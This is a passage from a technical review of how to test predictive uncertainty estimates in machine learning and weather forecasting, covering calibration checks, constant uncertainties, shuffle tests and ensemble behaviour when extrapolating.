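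For a random forest's predictions of how easily atoms diffuse through materials, the sum was 9.5, well above the limit of 1.1. The z-scores had a variance of 0.5, so the uncertainties were too large by a factor of about √2. Dividing them all by √2 lowered the sum to 0.77, just under the new limit of 0.83. The division could not change the order of the predictions or the removal curve, so the sum fell because the reference moved. Pernot's version can therefore detect an error in the size of the uncertainties that a pure ranking test would miss.

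Removal curves also don't need bins. In another dataset, on the stability of perovskite crystals, Pernot's curve dropped suddenly to zero near its end because a group of predictions had errors below 0.00000001. These look more like a fault in the data than good predictions. A check with 20 bins had hidden these tiny errors by averaging them with larger ones.

### Spread and error in weather ensembles

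Weather services have the longest experience with this question. They run a forecast many times from slightly different starting conditions and use the standard deviation among the resulting forecasts, called the spread, as the predicted uncertainty. In *Verifying the Relationship between Ensemble Forecast Spread and Skill*, Hopson, Weiss and Webster examined rainfall forecasts for the Brahmaputra basin from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). The correlation between spread and error was 0.33 to 0.41 at lead times of one to ten days.

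They estimated what a perfect ensemble would achieve by treating one randomly chosen member as the real weather. This gave correlations of 0.49 to 0.68, so the real ensemble reached between half and three-quarters of the possible value. But a simple statistical model, in which the error size depends only on the amount of rain forecast, did better by this measure. A positive correlation is therefore weak evidence that an ensemble is worth the computation it requires, unless the ensemble also beats such a simple model.

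#### Agreement on average

The most common check in weather centres compares averages instead of ranks. If the members and the real weather behave like draws from the same distribution, then for n members

mean squared error of the ensemble mean = (n + 1)/n × mean ensemble variance

The factor (n + 1)/n accounts for the sampling noise in the mean of a finite ensemble. The test checks only average calibration, so an ensemble can pass it even if its spread is wrong in almost every forecast.

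Dirkson and Buehner (2025), in *Are We Misdiagnosing Ensemble Forecast Reliability?*, show why. For forecasts without systematic bias, the expected difference between the two sides (spread minus error) is

excess variance − 2 × excess covariance

The excess variance is each member's variance over the season minus the variance of the real weather. The excess covariance is the covariance between members minus the covariance between a member and the real weather. The test requires only that the two terms cancel.

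In one of their simulations, the real weather has a variance of 1 and each member a variance of 4, an excess of 3. The covariance is 3.3 between members and 1.8 between a member and the real weather, an excess of 1.5. The first excess minus twice the second is 3 − 2 × 1.5 = 0, so both sides of the test are equal, at about 0.7. Yet the forecasts are far too extreme. When the ensemble mean is 3 units above normal, the real value is on average only 1.6 above. The expected spread is about 0.84 in every forecast, so the uncertainty is again constant and of the right average size, but it is too small when the ensemble predicts unusual weather and too large when it predicts near-normal weather.

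Dirkson and Buehner found the same cancellation in Canada's operational ensemble. In five-day forecasts of summer temperature for the south-eastern United States, the members varied too much, but the average spread matched the average error after bias correction. The ensemble still predicted extreme heat too often.

Acting on the average test can also make forecasts worse. In another simulation, the members again have a variance of 4, but the error exceeds the spread (1.0 against 0.4), so the usual advice would be to add spread. Adding random noise to the members makes the error and spread match at about 1.0. The correct fix is to halve every member's departure from normal, which reduces both to about 0.1.

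#### The slope between spread and error

A more informative check sorts the forecasts by spread, which makes it a test of consistency. Spaeth and Roberts (2026), in *Ensemble size effects on conditional reliability estimates*, fit a straight line to the squared error as a function of the ensemble variance. A perfect ensemble with unlimited members would have a slope of 1. With few members, the slope is lower even if nothing is wrong, because part of the variation in spread is noise that the errors don't follow. For a perfect ensemble,

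slope = variance of the true variances / (variance of the true variances + sampling noise)

In their simulated forecasts with moderately varying uncertainty, this is about 0.24 for 11 members, 0.61 for 51 and 0.89 for 250. Sampling noise also lowers the correlation. For log-normal uncertainties with b = 0.3 and normal errors, estimating the spread from ten members lowers the ceiling from 0.36 to 0.28.

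If the true uncertainty is the same in every forecast, the slope is zero for any finite ensemble, because all the variation in spread is noise. A flat line can therefore mean either that the spread misses real differences in risk or that the risk does not vary. The formula helps to distinguish these cases because a forecaster can estimate the expected slope from the ensemble members, without observations.

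Spaeth and Roberts did this for ECMWF temperature forecasts four weeks ahead. The slopes were well below 1 in many regions, but they differed significantly from the expected values over only about 15% of the area. Chance alone would produce significant differences over roughly 5%, so the forecasts probably have some real faults, but the small ensemble explains most of the flattening.

The results were even clearer for probabilities. For the chance that a week's temperature would fall in the middle third of past temperatures, the slope of observed frequency against forecast probability was 0.128, exactly as expected for a perfect ten-member ensemble. Most forecasts gave probabilities between 10% and 60%, but the corresponding frequencies ranged only from 27% to 34%. In a smaller test with 100 members, the probabilities ranged from 19% to 41% and the frequencies from 23% to 36%. The larger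 ensemble was better at separating more likely outcomes from less likely ones even though its probabilities varied less, which is another reason not to treat variation in reported uncertainties as information.

### The size of the error

Ranking predictions by risk is enough when the number of cases to refer or measure is fixed in advance, but a user who has to decide how many also needs to know how likely each prediction is to be right. Suppose a wrong answer costs $100 and a human check, which always finds the right answer, costs $20. The user should then refer every answer with less than an 80% chance of being right.

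If the model states 90% for easy questions and 50% for hard ones, the user refers the hard half, at an average cost of $15 per question. If it states 99% and 98%, the user refers none, at an average cost of $30. The AUROC is 0.74 in both cases, so it doesn't reflect the difference in cost. A ranking also can't show a chemist whether even the best predictions are accurate enough to use.

With enough checked answers from the same source, recalibrating each level separately can supply the missing scale, as it could for the uncertainties of 2.23 and 2.25. But recalibration can only change a constant confidence of 99% to 70%, the overall accuracy, and the user still can't tell which answers to refer. Its inability to supply a missing ranking is a good reason to value ranking, even for people who eventually need the size as well.

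## When a constant uncertainty is correct, and how to test it

A constant uncertainty can't rank predictions, but it can still be correct if every error has the same typical size, because then there is no ranking to find. Busk and colleagues and Dai and colleagues go too far in treating a Cv of zero as uninformative by definition. Cv measures only how much the uncertainties vary, and whether they should vary depends on the errors.

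Scientists sometimes have good reason to use a constant uncertainty. *Semi-empirical correction of ab initio harmonic properties by scaling factors* (2010) deals with calculated vibration frequencies of molecules, which chemists multiply by a single factor to match experiments. Suppose the remaining errors have the same typical size at every frequency and far exceed the experimental uncertainty. If the factor is fitted to a few hundred frequencies, the uncertainty of a new frequency is then almost exactly the root mean squared error of the fit, so a chemist can build an interval from that one published number.

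Jewson (2004), in *Probabilistic forecasts of temperature*, makes a similar case for weather. He sets the standard deviation of a temperature forecast to γ + δ × spread, with γ and δ fitted to past errors. If γ is large relative to δ × spread, the standard deviation hardly varies. For example, if the fit gives 1.9 + 0.1 × spread, and the spread averages 1 with a standard deviation of 0.3, calibration lowers Cv from 0.3 to 0.015. Replacing the calibrated standard deviation with a constant then lowers the average log-likelihood by only about 0.0002 nats. For ECMWF forecasts, Jewson found that including the spread improved the log-likelihood very little, though he adds that it might help more with extreme temperatures.

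Jewson also warns that the correlation between spread and error can be high even when the spread is useless. This seems wrong for normal errors, because the formula for the maximum correlation gives only about 0.02 between correct uncertainties with a Cv of 0.015 and the absolute errors.

### A straight line with equal noise

Linear regression shows how nearly constant a correct uncertainty can be. Suppose the true relation is a straight line and the noise has the same standard deviation everywhere. For a line fitted to n points, Penn State's *Prediction Interval for a New Response* gives the variance of the prediction error at input x as

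s² (1 + 1/n + (x − x̄)²/Sxx)

Here s² is the estimated noise variance, x̄ is the mean of the training inputs, and Sxx is the sum of their squared distances from x̄. The 1 stands for the noise in the new outcome and 1/n for uncertainty about the height of the line. The last term comes from uncertainty about the slope, which matters more the further x is from x̄.

Let n = 100, Sxx = 100 and x̄ = 0, so the training inputs have a standard deviation of about 1.

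| Input x | Variance ÷ s² | Standard deviation compared with s |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.01 | 0.5% larger |
| 2 | 1.05 | 2.5% larger |
| 10 | 2.01 | 42% larger |

If the test inputs are normally distributed like the training inputs, the correct uncertainties have a Cv of about 0.007. A model that reported s for every input would be nearly perfect on this test set but clearly wrong at x = 10. With more data, a constant works over a wider range of inputs. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Prediction Intervals* notes that the standard deviation approaches s as n grows, and with n and Sxx both at 10,000 it exceeds s by only 0.5% even at x = 10.

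All of this assumes a straight line is the right model. Penn State allows the formula only for inputs within the scope of the model, and x = 10 is far outside it. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and the true relation adds a slight curve, 0.1x², to the line. A test for curvature on 100 points would miss it about 70% of the time. At x = 10, the fitted line would be off by about 9.9, seven times the reported standard deviation of 1.4.

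### How a constant arises wrongly

The most common cause of constant uncertainty is a noise model that assumes equal variance. Dai and colleagues explain that ordinary least-squares training is equivalent to maximum likelihood with a single unknown variance. *Variational Variance* (2020) describes the usual procedure, which fits the predictions first and then sets the variance to the mean squared residual. This gives every input the same variance, even if half the data are much noisier than the rest. The paper adds that people often assume equal variance "out of convenience". Scalia and colleagues give a reason to doubt the assumption in chemistry, where large datasets often combine values from several methods with different noise levels.

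A developer may also report a model's test-set error as the uncertainty of every new prediction. This hides any difference between inputs, and it is wrong even on average if the mix of inputs changes. In the example where errors have a standard deviation of 1 for easy inputs and 3 for hard ones, the test-set error is 2.24. If 90% of the next batch are hard, the root mean squared error rises to 2.86.

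Fixed-width conformal intervals have the same fault, because they also turn the errors from all inputs into one number.

An ensemble can produce a constant uncertainty when its members make the same predictions everywhere. In the variance formula that Busk and colleagues use, the epistemic part is zero wherever the members' predictions match, even if they are wrong. For example, five least-squares lines fitted to the same data from different starting points all end at the same line, so the epistemic variance is zero at x = 10 as well as at x = 0. If each member also has the same noise variance at every input, the total variance is constant. Training each member on a different resample of the data would make their predictions differ somewhat.

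A Gaussian process can do the same if its length scale, the distance over which outcomes are assumed to be similar, is badly fitted. With the most common correlation function, one noise-free training point at distance d leaves a share 1 − exp(−d²/ℓ²) of the initial variance, where ℓ is the length scale. If ℓ is a third of d, 99.99% remains, so the predicted uncertainty is almost constant except very close to the data. If ℓ is ten times d, only 1% remains, and the predicted uncertainty is little more than the noise term.

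A well-fitted length scale doesn't solve the whole problem, because once the parameters are fixed, the variance depends on where the training inputs lie and not on how large the errors are there. Boruah used a single noise term for all steels, which helps explain why the Gaussian process's intervals were too narrow for the strongest ones.

### Looking for a pattern in the squared errors

Statisticians have tested for unequal error sizes since at least the 1960s. A widely used form of the Breusch–Pagan test has four steps:

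1. Compute the model's errors on cases it did not train on, and square them.
2. Fit a linear regression that predicts the squared errors from k input features.
3. Multiply the regression's R², the share of the variation it explains, by the number of cases n.
4. Compare the result with the 95th percentile of the chi-squared distribution with k degrees of freedom, which is 3.84 for one feature. A larger value is evidence that the error size depends on the features.

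Testing on new cases matters because training errors can show the opposite pattern to errors on new cases. In linear regression, the variance of a training error is the noise variance times [1 − 1/n − (x − x̄)²/Sxx], so training errors tend to be smallest at the edges of the data, where new predictions are least certain.

The Breusch–Pagan test detects only trends in which the errors grow or shrink as a feature increases. It would probably miss the pattern in the artificial data of Braun and colleagues, where the errors grow in both directions from the centre. The White test can detect this pattern because it adds the square of every feature and the product of every pair. But two features give 5 terms, while the 25 features in Boruah's steel data give 350, and that dataset has only 437 steels. With many features, a tester can choose a few in advance or train a flexible model to predict the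 squared errors, much as the ERT trains one to predict missed intervals.

A positive result can occur even when the noise is constant. Suppose the noise has a variance of 1 everywhere, but someone fits a straight line to a relation with an extra 0.5x² term. The mean squared error is then about 1.25 at the centre of the data and 3.25 at x = 2. Plotting the signed errors against x would show the curve. It is better to fix the predictions, but until someone does, a constant uncertainty is still wrong for them.

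### Comparing with the best constant

Errors can follow a pattern that the model's own uncertainties don't capture. To check whether they capture it, a tester can compare the model's uncertainties with a constant one, using the same predictions for both. On held-out data, the tester sets the constant to the root mean squared error and fits one scaling factor for the model's uncertainties, so that a wrong overall size doesn't decide the result. The tester then computes the log score for each case in a separate test set, once with each type of uncertainty, and checks whether the model's uncertainties score clearly better on average.

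*Predicting Surgery Duration with Neural Heteroscedastic Regression* (2017) uses a baseline of this kind, with the constant chosen on validation data. The best model with constant uncertainty had a log score of 1.062, and the best with varying uncertainty had 0.467. The gap of 0.60 nats means the second model gave the actual durations about 1.8 times as much probability density, as a geometric mean. Some of the gap may come from the assumed distributions, which were Laplace for the first model and gamma for the second. But every model with varying uncertainty beat every model with a constant one, so the variation was probably useful.

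The tester should also check that learning to predict uncertainty hasn't made the predictions themselves worse. Under the log score for normal forecasts, a training example with a predicted uncertainty of 3 has one-ninth as much influence on the prediction as an example with the same error and an uncertainty of 1. *Faithful Heteroscedastic Regression with Neural Networks* (2022) warns that a network can therefore raise its uncertainty where it predicts badly instead of improving the prediction. Its uncertainties may then correctly reflect the size of its errors, even though it could have avoided those errors. The paper calls a model faithful if its mean squared error is no worse than that of the same kind of network trained only to predict the mean.

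### Shuffling the uncertainties

The shuffle test checks whether the uncertainties fit their own inputs better than they fit inputs chosen at random. The tester leaves the predictions in place, shuffles the uncertainties among the test cases and recomputes the log score, perhaps 1,000 times. If the original pairing scores better than 95% of the shuffles, the uncertainties contain some information about the size of the errors.

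Shuffling a strictly constant uncertainty changes nothing, so the test is useful only when the uncertainties vary, but even slight variation can be enough. With reported uncertainties of 2.23 for easy inputs and 2.25 for hard ones, roughly 50 cases give a good chance of detecting the link between uncertainty and difficulty. This is possible because, although shuffling changes the score only slightly, the random fluctuations in that change are just as small.

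A model can pass this test and still do worse than a constant. Suppose the errors have a standard deviation of 1.0 for half the inputs and 1.2 for the other half, but the model exaggerates the difference:

| Reported uncertainties | Loss in log score compared with the correct uncertainties |
|---|---|
| 1.0 and 1.2 (correct) | 0 |
| 1.10 for every input | 0.008 |
| 0.6 and 1.8 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 and 1.8, shuffled | 0.39 |

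The exaggerated uncertainties beat their shuffled version because they have the right order, but the constant is far better than both. *Probabilistic supervised learning* (2018) also prefers a constant predictor as the baseline. It objects to permuting a dataset's features or labels, on the grounds that only removing access to the input guarantees that a model doesn't use it. That objection doesn't rule out shuffling finished uncertainties, but the shuffle should supplement the constant baseline rather than replace it.

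Sometimes the uncertainties grow with the predicted value. An ordinary shuffle would break that link, so the original uncertainties would look informative by comparison, even if a user could have derived them from the predictions alone. *Routing Probes Can Improve Without New Information* (2026) addresses a similar problem by grouping cases into blocks of ten with similar model outputs and shuffling only within each block. It repeats this 20 times and scores each shuffled set separately. Averaging the shuffled uncertainties first would bring them close to a constant. The paper describes the method as approximate, because the cases in a block are less alike when the outputs have many dimensions.

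A failed shuffle test can also show that the variation in the reported uncertainties is only noise. Pernot simulated a case where the true uncertainty was constant but each reported value was estimated from just five numbers. The reported uncertainties varied widely and were unrelated to the errors, although they were calibrated on average after allowing for the small samples. In such a case, the noisy values score about 0.21 nats worse than a constant, even after all of them are rescaled by the best single factor. That is almost as much as the 0.26 nats lost by ignoring the difference between the easy and hard inputs.

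The three tests together distinguish several cases:

| Errors vary with the inputs? | Compared with the best constant | Effect of shuffling | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not detectably | No better | None | A constant may be right, and any reported variation may be noise |
| Yes | Reported uncertainty is constant | None | The model misses a real pattern |
| Yes | Better | Worse score | The uncertainties are informative, though perhaps not fully correct |
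| Yes | Worse | Worse score | The order is partly right but the sizes are wrong; recalibrate each level |
| Yes | Worse | None | The reported variation misses the pattern |
| Not detectably | Better | Worse score | The uncertainties follow a pattern that the regression missed |

### Telling a true constant from a missed pattern

Failing to find variation in the size of the errors is convincing evidence for a constant uncertainty only if the test had enough data to detect it. In the next table, the errors are normally distributed and larger for half the inputs, and the tester knows which feature separates the halves. The last column gives the approximate number of cases needed for an 80% chance of detecting the difference with the Breusch–Pagan test.

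| Ratio of the two error sizes | Cv of the correct uncertainties | Cost of the best constant (nats) | Test cases needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 50 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 70 |
| 1.5 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 130 |
| 1.2 | 0.09 | 0.008 | 500 |
| 1.1 | 0.05 | 0.002 | 1,800 |

A difference too small to detect with 500 cases worsens the log score by less than 0.01 nats on average, which is fairly reassuring. Comparing log scores takes more data when the pattern is mild, about 1,900 cases at a ratio of 1.2. Heavy tails also increase the number of cases needed. With Laplace errors, detecting the two smallest differences would take about two and a half times as many.

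Rare inputs with large errors are a bigger worry than mild patterns. If 2% of inputs have errors three times as large as the rest, a constant uncertainty of the right average size gives those inputs 95% intervals that contain the true value only about 52% of the time. A random test set of 50 cases has a 36% chance of including none of these inputs, in which case no test on that set can detect the problem.

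Simulation can show whether a method can report varying uncertainties. *How to Evaluate Uncertainty Estimates in Machine Learning for Regression?* (2021) recommends keeping the inputs and simulating the outcomes from a known function with a known noise level at each input. The tester can then check the coverage at every input, which isn't possible with real data. Someone who suspects that a constant uncertainty is wrong could simulate noise that doubles across the inputs and retrain the model. If the model still reports a constant uncertainty, then its constant uncertainty on the real data is no evidence that the real errors are of equal size.

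### When to treat a constant as a failure

A constant uncertainty is a failure if errors on new cases clearly vary with something the user could know in advance, such as molecule size. A Cv near zero is weaker evidence on its own, but it is a reason to test the errors and find out where the constant came from. Most of the causes above are easy to find by reading how the method computes its uncertainty.

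A constant uncertainty is more credible when the model could have predicted one that varies. *Faithful Heteroscedastic Regression with Neural Networks* notes that a network with a separate output for the variance can learn a constant if the true variance is constant. If such a network finds the variation in simulated data but predicts a constant on the real data, and several hundred test errors show no trend, the constant is probably close to right for inputs like those in the test set.

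## Whether uncertainty should grow away from the training data

A test set from the same source as the training data can't show how a model's uncertainties behave on new kinds of input. Many researchers want epistemic uncertainty, the part that comes from the model's lack of knowledge, to be low where training examples are dense and to rise with distance from them. *JUCAL* (Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual reason, that predictions tend to get worse far from the data. It applies this requirement only when there is no strong prior knowledge. Someone who knows that a relation is a straight line, for example, may be able to extrapolate it with confidence.

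### Distance-awareness

Ataei, Khojasteh and Dhiman (2026), in *Draining Fictitious Knots*, turn the demand into a definition. An uncertainty is distance-aware if it increases with the distance between the input and the training data. To measure this, they compute the gradient of the uncertainty u at many test inputs x, and find the reference point τ nearest to each. Sampled distance-awareness (SDA) is then

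SDA = share of test inputs where ∇u(x) · (x − τ) ≥ 0

The product is positive if the uncertainty rises in the direction away from τ. If the uncertainty's gradient points in random directions, the score is about 50%.

A constant uncertainty scores 100%, because its gradient is zero everywhere and zero satisfies the condition. Requiring a strictly positive product would exclude it, but a rise of one part in a billion would still count as much as a tenfold rise. SDA also ignores scale, so uncertainties a thousand times too small can score 100%. Like the coefficient of variation, it needs to be used with a calibration test.

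In experiments with 2 and 100 input dimensions, a Gaussian process scored 100% and 99.6%, while ensembles scored between 45% and 53%. This is weak evidence against ensembles because, in the two-dimensional experiment, the 1,000 training points covered the whole square from which the test inputs came, but SDA measured distance from only five of them. There is no reason to expect an ensemble trained on all 1,000 points to be less certain away from those five.

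The paper's main finding is about a different method, which bounds the error separately for each coordinate. If the reference points are (−1, 0) and (1, 2), the method also treats (−1, 2) and (1, 0) as known, because each of their coordinates appears in the data. Both are two units from the nearest real point. With m reference points in n dimensions, there are mⁿ such combinations, of which only m are real. Ataei and colleagues fix this by adding a term that grows with the distance to the nearest real point, which raised SDA from 84–87% to over 99% in two dimensions. Checking the range of each feature separately can lead to the same mistake, because a molecule can have an ordinary mass and an ordinary charge but an unusual combination of the two.

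### Gaussian processes far from the data

A Gaussian process assumes that outcomes at nearby inputs are correlated, so each training example reduces the uncertainty around it. Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026), in *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies*, use its variance formula to estimate how well a robot's training demonstrations cover a new situation:

variance at x = k(x, x) − k(x, Z) (K + λI)⁻¹ k(Z, x)

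Here k measures the similarity of two inputs, Z is the set of training inputs, K holds the similarities between them, and λ is the noise variance. The first term is the prior variance, or the variance before any data. The second is how much the training data reduce that variance, and it shrinks to zero as x moves away from all the training inputs.

With the most common similarity function, the reduction fades quickly. The table gives the standard deviation at various distances from a single noise-free training point.

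| Distance ÷ length scale | Standard deviation as a share of its prior value |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 47% |
| 1 | 80% |
| 2 | 99% |
| 3 | 99.99% |

Beyond about two length scales, the uncertainty is practically constant again. It still rises by a tiny amount, which is enough for a high SDA. By contrast, the uncertainty of the fitted straight line in the linear-regression example grows without limit.

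Predicted uncertainty should level off away from the training data if outcomes there vary about as much as the prior assumes. A temperature forecast for next month, for example, is about as uncertain as one for the month after, because both are limited by the normal variation for the season. Levelling off is wrong if the outcomes keep growing. Chen and Ferson (2026), in *Conformalised Imprecise Inference for Robust Extrapolation Under Limited Data*, use the standard example of y = x³ plus noise, with 40 training points between −4 and 4 and predictions from −8 to 8. Suppose a Gaussian process has a prior mean of 0, a length scale of 1, and a prior standard deviation equal to that of the training outcomes, about 24. At x = 8 it predicts roughly 0 ± 24, but the true value is 512, about 21 predicted standard deviations away.

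### The gap between two clusters

An input can also be far from the data because it lies in a gap between two groups of training examples. Uncertainty should rise in the gap, but perhaps less than it does outside the data, because the gap has training examples on both sides. For example, a Gaussian process with a length scale of 3 and noise-free training points at −3 and 3 has a standard deviation of 59% of the prior value at 0 and 79% at 6, although both inputs are 3 units from the nearest training point. Distance to the nearest example therefore doesn't fully determine the uncertainty, even for a Gaussian process, which is the method that best fits the definition of distance-awareness.

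Some neural-network methods can't produce a rise in the gap at all. Consider a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, each of which outputs zero up to some threshold and then rises in a straight line. Suppose Monte Carlo dropout switches off each unit with probability p. If hᵢ(x) is the output of unit i and wᵢ its weight, then

variance of the prediction = p(1 − p) × sum of wᵢ² hᵢ(x)²

Each term is the square of a function that is flat and then rises, so its curve never goes above the straight line between any two of its points. The same is true of the sum. Halfway between two clusters, the variance therefore can't exceed the average of the variances at the clusters, whatever the weights. If the variance is low at both clusters, it must also be low between them. This proof doesn't apply to deeper networks.

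Simple variational methods have a similar limitation. They represent uncertainty about the network by giving each weight an independent normal distribution. If only the output weights are uncertain, the variance is again a sum of squares like the one above. A full Bayesian calculation avoids the problem by letting the weights vary together, so that changes in two weights can cancel at the clusters but not between them. Keller and colleagues cite earlier work in which these methods underestimated the variance between separated regions of data.

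The survey post *Neural uncertainty estimation review article (for alignment)* describes a related pattern in a curve fitted to six points. Dropout and the variational method were less confident than ensembles near the data but more confident away from it. This is a single toy example, although the post suggests the pattern is more general.

### Carbon crystals under compression and stretching

*Comparative study of ensemble-based uncertainty quantification methods for neural network interatomic potentials* (Kurniawan, Wen and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest evidence against relying on ensembles in extrapolation. An interatomic potential is a fast model that predicts the energy of a group of atoms and the forces between them. The dataset contained quantum-mechanical calculations for 4,788 arrangements of carbon atoms in graphene, graphite and diamond, of which 10% were set aside for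 testing. Kurniawan and colleagues compared four kinds of ensemble, each with 100 members: bootstrap ensembles, dropout ensembles (at a rate of 10%), random-initialisation ensembles (which start each member from different weights) and snapshot ensembles (which save one network at many points during its training).

On the test arrangements, all four had similar errors, with a root mean squared energy error of 6 to 9 meV (thousandths of an electronvolt) per atom. The average uncertainties were similar in size to the average errors, except that bootstrapping often gave uncertainties that were too small. An ordinary test would therefore have given little warning of the later results.

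Kurniawan and colleagues then compressed and stretched each crystal in small steps and compared the predicted energies with new quantum-mechanical calculations. Near the atoms' natural spacing, the predictions for graphene and graphite were accurate. Further away, the uncertainty rose more slowly than the error, then levelled off or fell while the error kept growing. All four kinds of ensemble did this for all three crystals. For graphene and graphite, the effect appeared only when they extended the range from 10% to 20% either side of the natural spacing.

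The results for diamond were worse. Most of the reference energies lay outside the band of one standard deviation, which should contain about two-thirds of them, and the predicted energy levelled off as the crystal was stretched, when it should have risen. The training data included diamond only with the small distortions that occur at ordinary simulation temperatures. Kurniawan and colleagues plotted each atom's local surroundings along the two directions that account for 98% of the variation in the training data, and the atoms from the diamond test hardly overlapped with those from the training examples.

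One of several explanations they considered was that the networks used the hyperbolic tangent, whose output is limited to the range from −1 to 1. Far from the data, most units might reach one of these limits and stop responding to changes in the input, so the members' predictions would stop moving apart. In graphene compressed to a lattice spacing of 2.0 Å, where the uncertainty was low, the final units were at their limits. At 2.3 Å, where the uncertainty was higher, their outputs were more varied. But the units were also at their limits near the natural spacing, inside the training range, so this can't be the whole explanation.

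Raising the dropout rate increased the uncertainties for stretched diamond but made little difference under compression, and at 80% the network could no longer learn the shape of the energy curve. SchNet, a graph neural network with a different design, was also overconfident in extrapolation, and its uncertainty levelled off in some cases. The cause is still unclear, but it isn't specific to one architecture.

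A ReLU network continues in a straight line beyond its outermost bend, as Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) point out in *Exactness at Inference*. The members of an ensemble learn similar slopes at the edge of the data, so their disagreement rises slowly even when the true curve bends away. Suppose they fit y = x³ up to x = 4, where the slope is 48, and their slopes have a standard deviation of 2.4. At x = 5, the spread is 2.4 and the error is 13. At x = 8, the spread is 9.6 and the error is 256. The spread grows in proportion to the distance from the data, while the error grows much faster. In an experiment by Rocha and colleagues with a different curve, an ensemble's disagreement in extrapolation was only 9% of its error.

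### Where ensembles gave useful warnings

Ensembles can do much better than this. *Physics Attention Transformer Surrogate for Rapid Vertical Instability Growth Rate Prediction* (Kumar, Clauser and colleagues, 2026) describes a model for tokamaks, machines that hold a hot plasma in a magnetic field. A tall plasma can drift up or down into the wall, and the model predicts how fast the drift would grow. It takes less than 40 milliseconds, compared with about three minutes for the physics code that supplied its training values. The data came from a past experiment, Alcator C-Mod, and from simulations of a newer machine, SPARC.

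The uncertainty was the standard deviation among the predictions of five networks. Its rank correlation with distance from the centre of the training data was 0.73. Errors also tended to be larger where the uncertainty was higher. The mean absolute error was 3.1 per second in the quarter of test cases with the lowest uncertainty and 18.3 per second in the quarter with the highest.

Coverage still fell as the cases became more unusual:

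| Test cases | Coverage of 90% intervals | Coverage of 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|
| C-Mod | 89.2% | 94.1% |
| All SPARC simulations | 86.8% | 92.3% |
| SPARC, very tall or high-pressure plasmas | 81.4% | 88.7% |

In the last group, the 95% intervals missed 11.3% of the values, more than twice the expected 5%. The intervals widened, but not enough. Kumar and colleagues therefore treat a large spread as a warning, and recommend using the slower code, extra monitoring or cautious control when the spread exceeds 2.5 times its average on validation data.

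This test was milder than the one on carbon, because the networks trained on data from both machines and the extreme SPARC cases were probably near the edge of the training data rather than far beyond it. Distance from the centre also can't reveal a gap between the C-Mod and SPARC data, because the centre may lie in that gap.

A second favourable result concerns interatomic potentials. *A latent-space extrapolation grade built into graph atomic cluster expansion foundation potentials* (Lysogorskiy, Bochkarev and Drautz, 2026) proposes a distance measure that needs less computation than an ensemble, but an ensemble of three networks ranked the errors better. The rank correlation between the networks' disagreement and the force error was 0.72 on data like the training set and 0.85 on a different dataset. For the chosen distance measure, it was 0.38 and 0.54, or 0.50 and 0.62 after averaging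 over neighbouring atoms.

The same ensemble also flagged both compression and stretching in simple crystals. This is consistent with the carbon results, because the test required only that the ensemble's spread grow tenfold at some point, not that it keep growing. The high correlations, which cover a wide variety of atoms, are also compatible with a fall in uncertainty under extreme compression of one crystal.

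Ensembles can also rank errors poorly without any shift. In *Knowing when to trust machine-learned interatomic potentials*, Mehdi, Cho and Isayev (2026) tested four networks on 3.76 million held-out molecules and found a rank correlation of only 0.23 between disagreement and error. They attribute this to members trained on the same data making the same mistakes on poorly represented molecules. Results for the same type of model range from 0.23 to 0.85, so each ensemble needs its own test.

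### Distance is not the same as ignorance

The examples so far assume that uncertainty should rise with distance from the training data. The strongest objection, from Rocha and colleagues, is that the training data can determine the answer to a distant question without determining the answer to a closer one.

Their example is the function sin(x² + y²), which depends only on the distance r from the origin. They trained networks on 1,200 points with r between 1 and 2.2 and tested them with r between 2.2 and 4. Because the sine repeats every 2π, some distant points have the same value as points in the training region. At r = 3, for example, r² is 9, and subtracting 2π gives 2.72, which is the r² of a point at r = 1.65. Anyone who has worked out the rule can therefore read off the answer from the data. The answers alternate between fixed and open in bands:

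| r | Share of test points | Do the rule and the data fix the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| 2.20–2.70 | 22% | No |
| 2.70–3.34 | 34% | Yes |
| 3.34–3.68 | 22% | No |
| 3.68–4.00 | 22% | Yes |

In total, the data determined the answers to 56.3% of the questions. Two signals of uncertainty were higher for these questions than for those the data left open. Their average distance from the training data was 1.16, compared with 0.82, and the disagreement among an ensemble of six networks was 0.78, compared with 0.57.

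The example proves that distance from the training data is not the same as ignorance, but it doesn't prove that ignorance usually falls as distance grows. The band next to the training region is always open, which lowers the average distance of the open points. If the test covered many more bands, the open points and the rest would have almost the same average distance.

A predicted uncertainty also has to describe the errors of the model that produces it, including errors that a better model could avoid. The networks had not learned that the function repeats. Although its true values lie between −1 and 1, their average error was 4.43 on the fixed points and 4.21 on the open ones. For someone using those predictions, slightly more uncertainty about the fixed points was correct. The real fault was that the uncertainty was too small, since the networks' disagreement was less than a quarter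 of the error on both kinds of point.

Confidence far from the training data is justified only if the assumed rule is right. Rocha and colleagues found the exact rule with a program that searches through formulas, and its error on the fixed points was practically zero. But the program's list of building blocks included the sine function. When they removed it, the program returned a wrong formula without any warning, although the formula's poor fit to the training data revealed the error.

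Another of their experiments shows that the right amount of uncertainty can depend on direction. The target was 1/r², and the networks received only r, so their predictions could not depend on the angle. The error stayed at about 0.05 at new angles but rose to 4.88 at new distances from the origin. A rule that raised the uncertainty equally in both directions would have overstated it at new angles.

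A similar question arises in classification, where an unfamiliar input can still rule out some answers. The survey post gives the example of a model trained only on digits that is then given the letter B. The post argues against assigning equal probabilities to all ten digits, because a B looks much more like an 8 than a 2.

### Why calibration doesn't carry over

Calibrating on held-out data scales the uncertainties to match the errors on inputs similar to the training data. It can't show how large the errors are on other inputs, as in Young's example of two regions, and even the guarantee of conformal prediction doesn't hold there.

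Heiss and colleagues identify a further problem. The usual methods adjust the total uncertainty with one number, although the aleatoric and epistemic parts may be wrong by different factors. Suppose a model reports the noise correctly, with a standard deviation of 1, but its ensemble spread is always a third of the right size:

| | Noise | Reported spread | Right spread | Reported total | Right total |
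|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near the data | 1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.005 | 1.04 |
| Far from the data | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1.41 | 3.16 |

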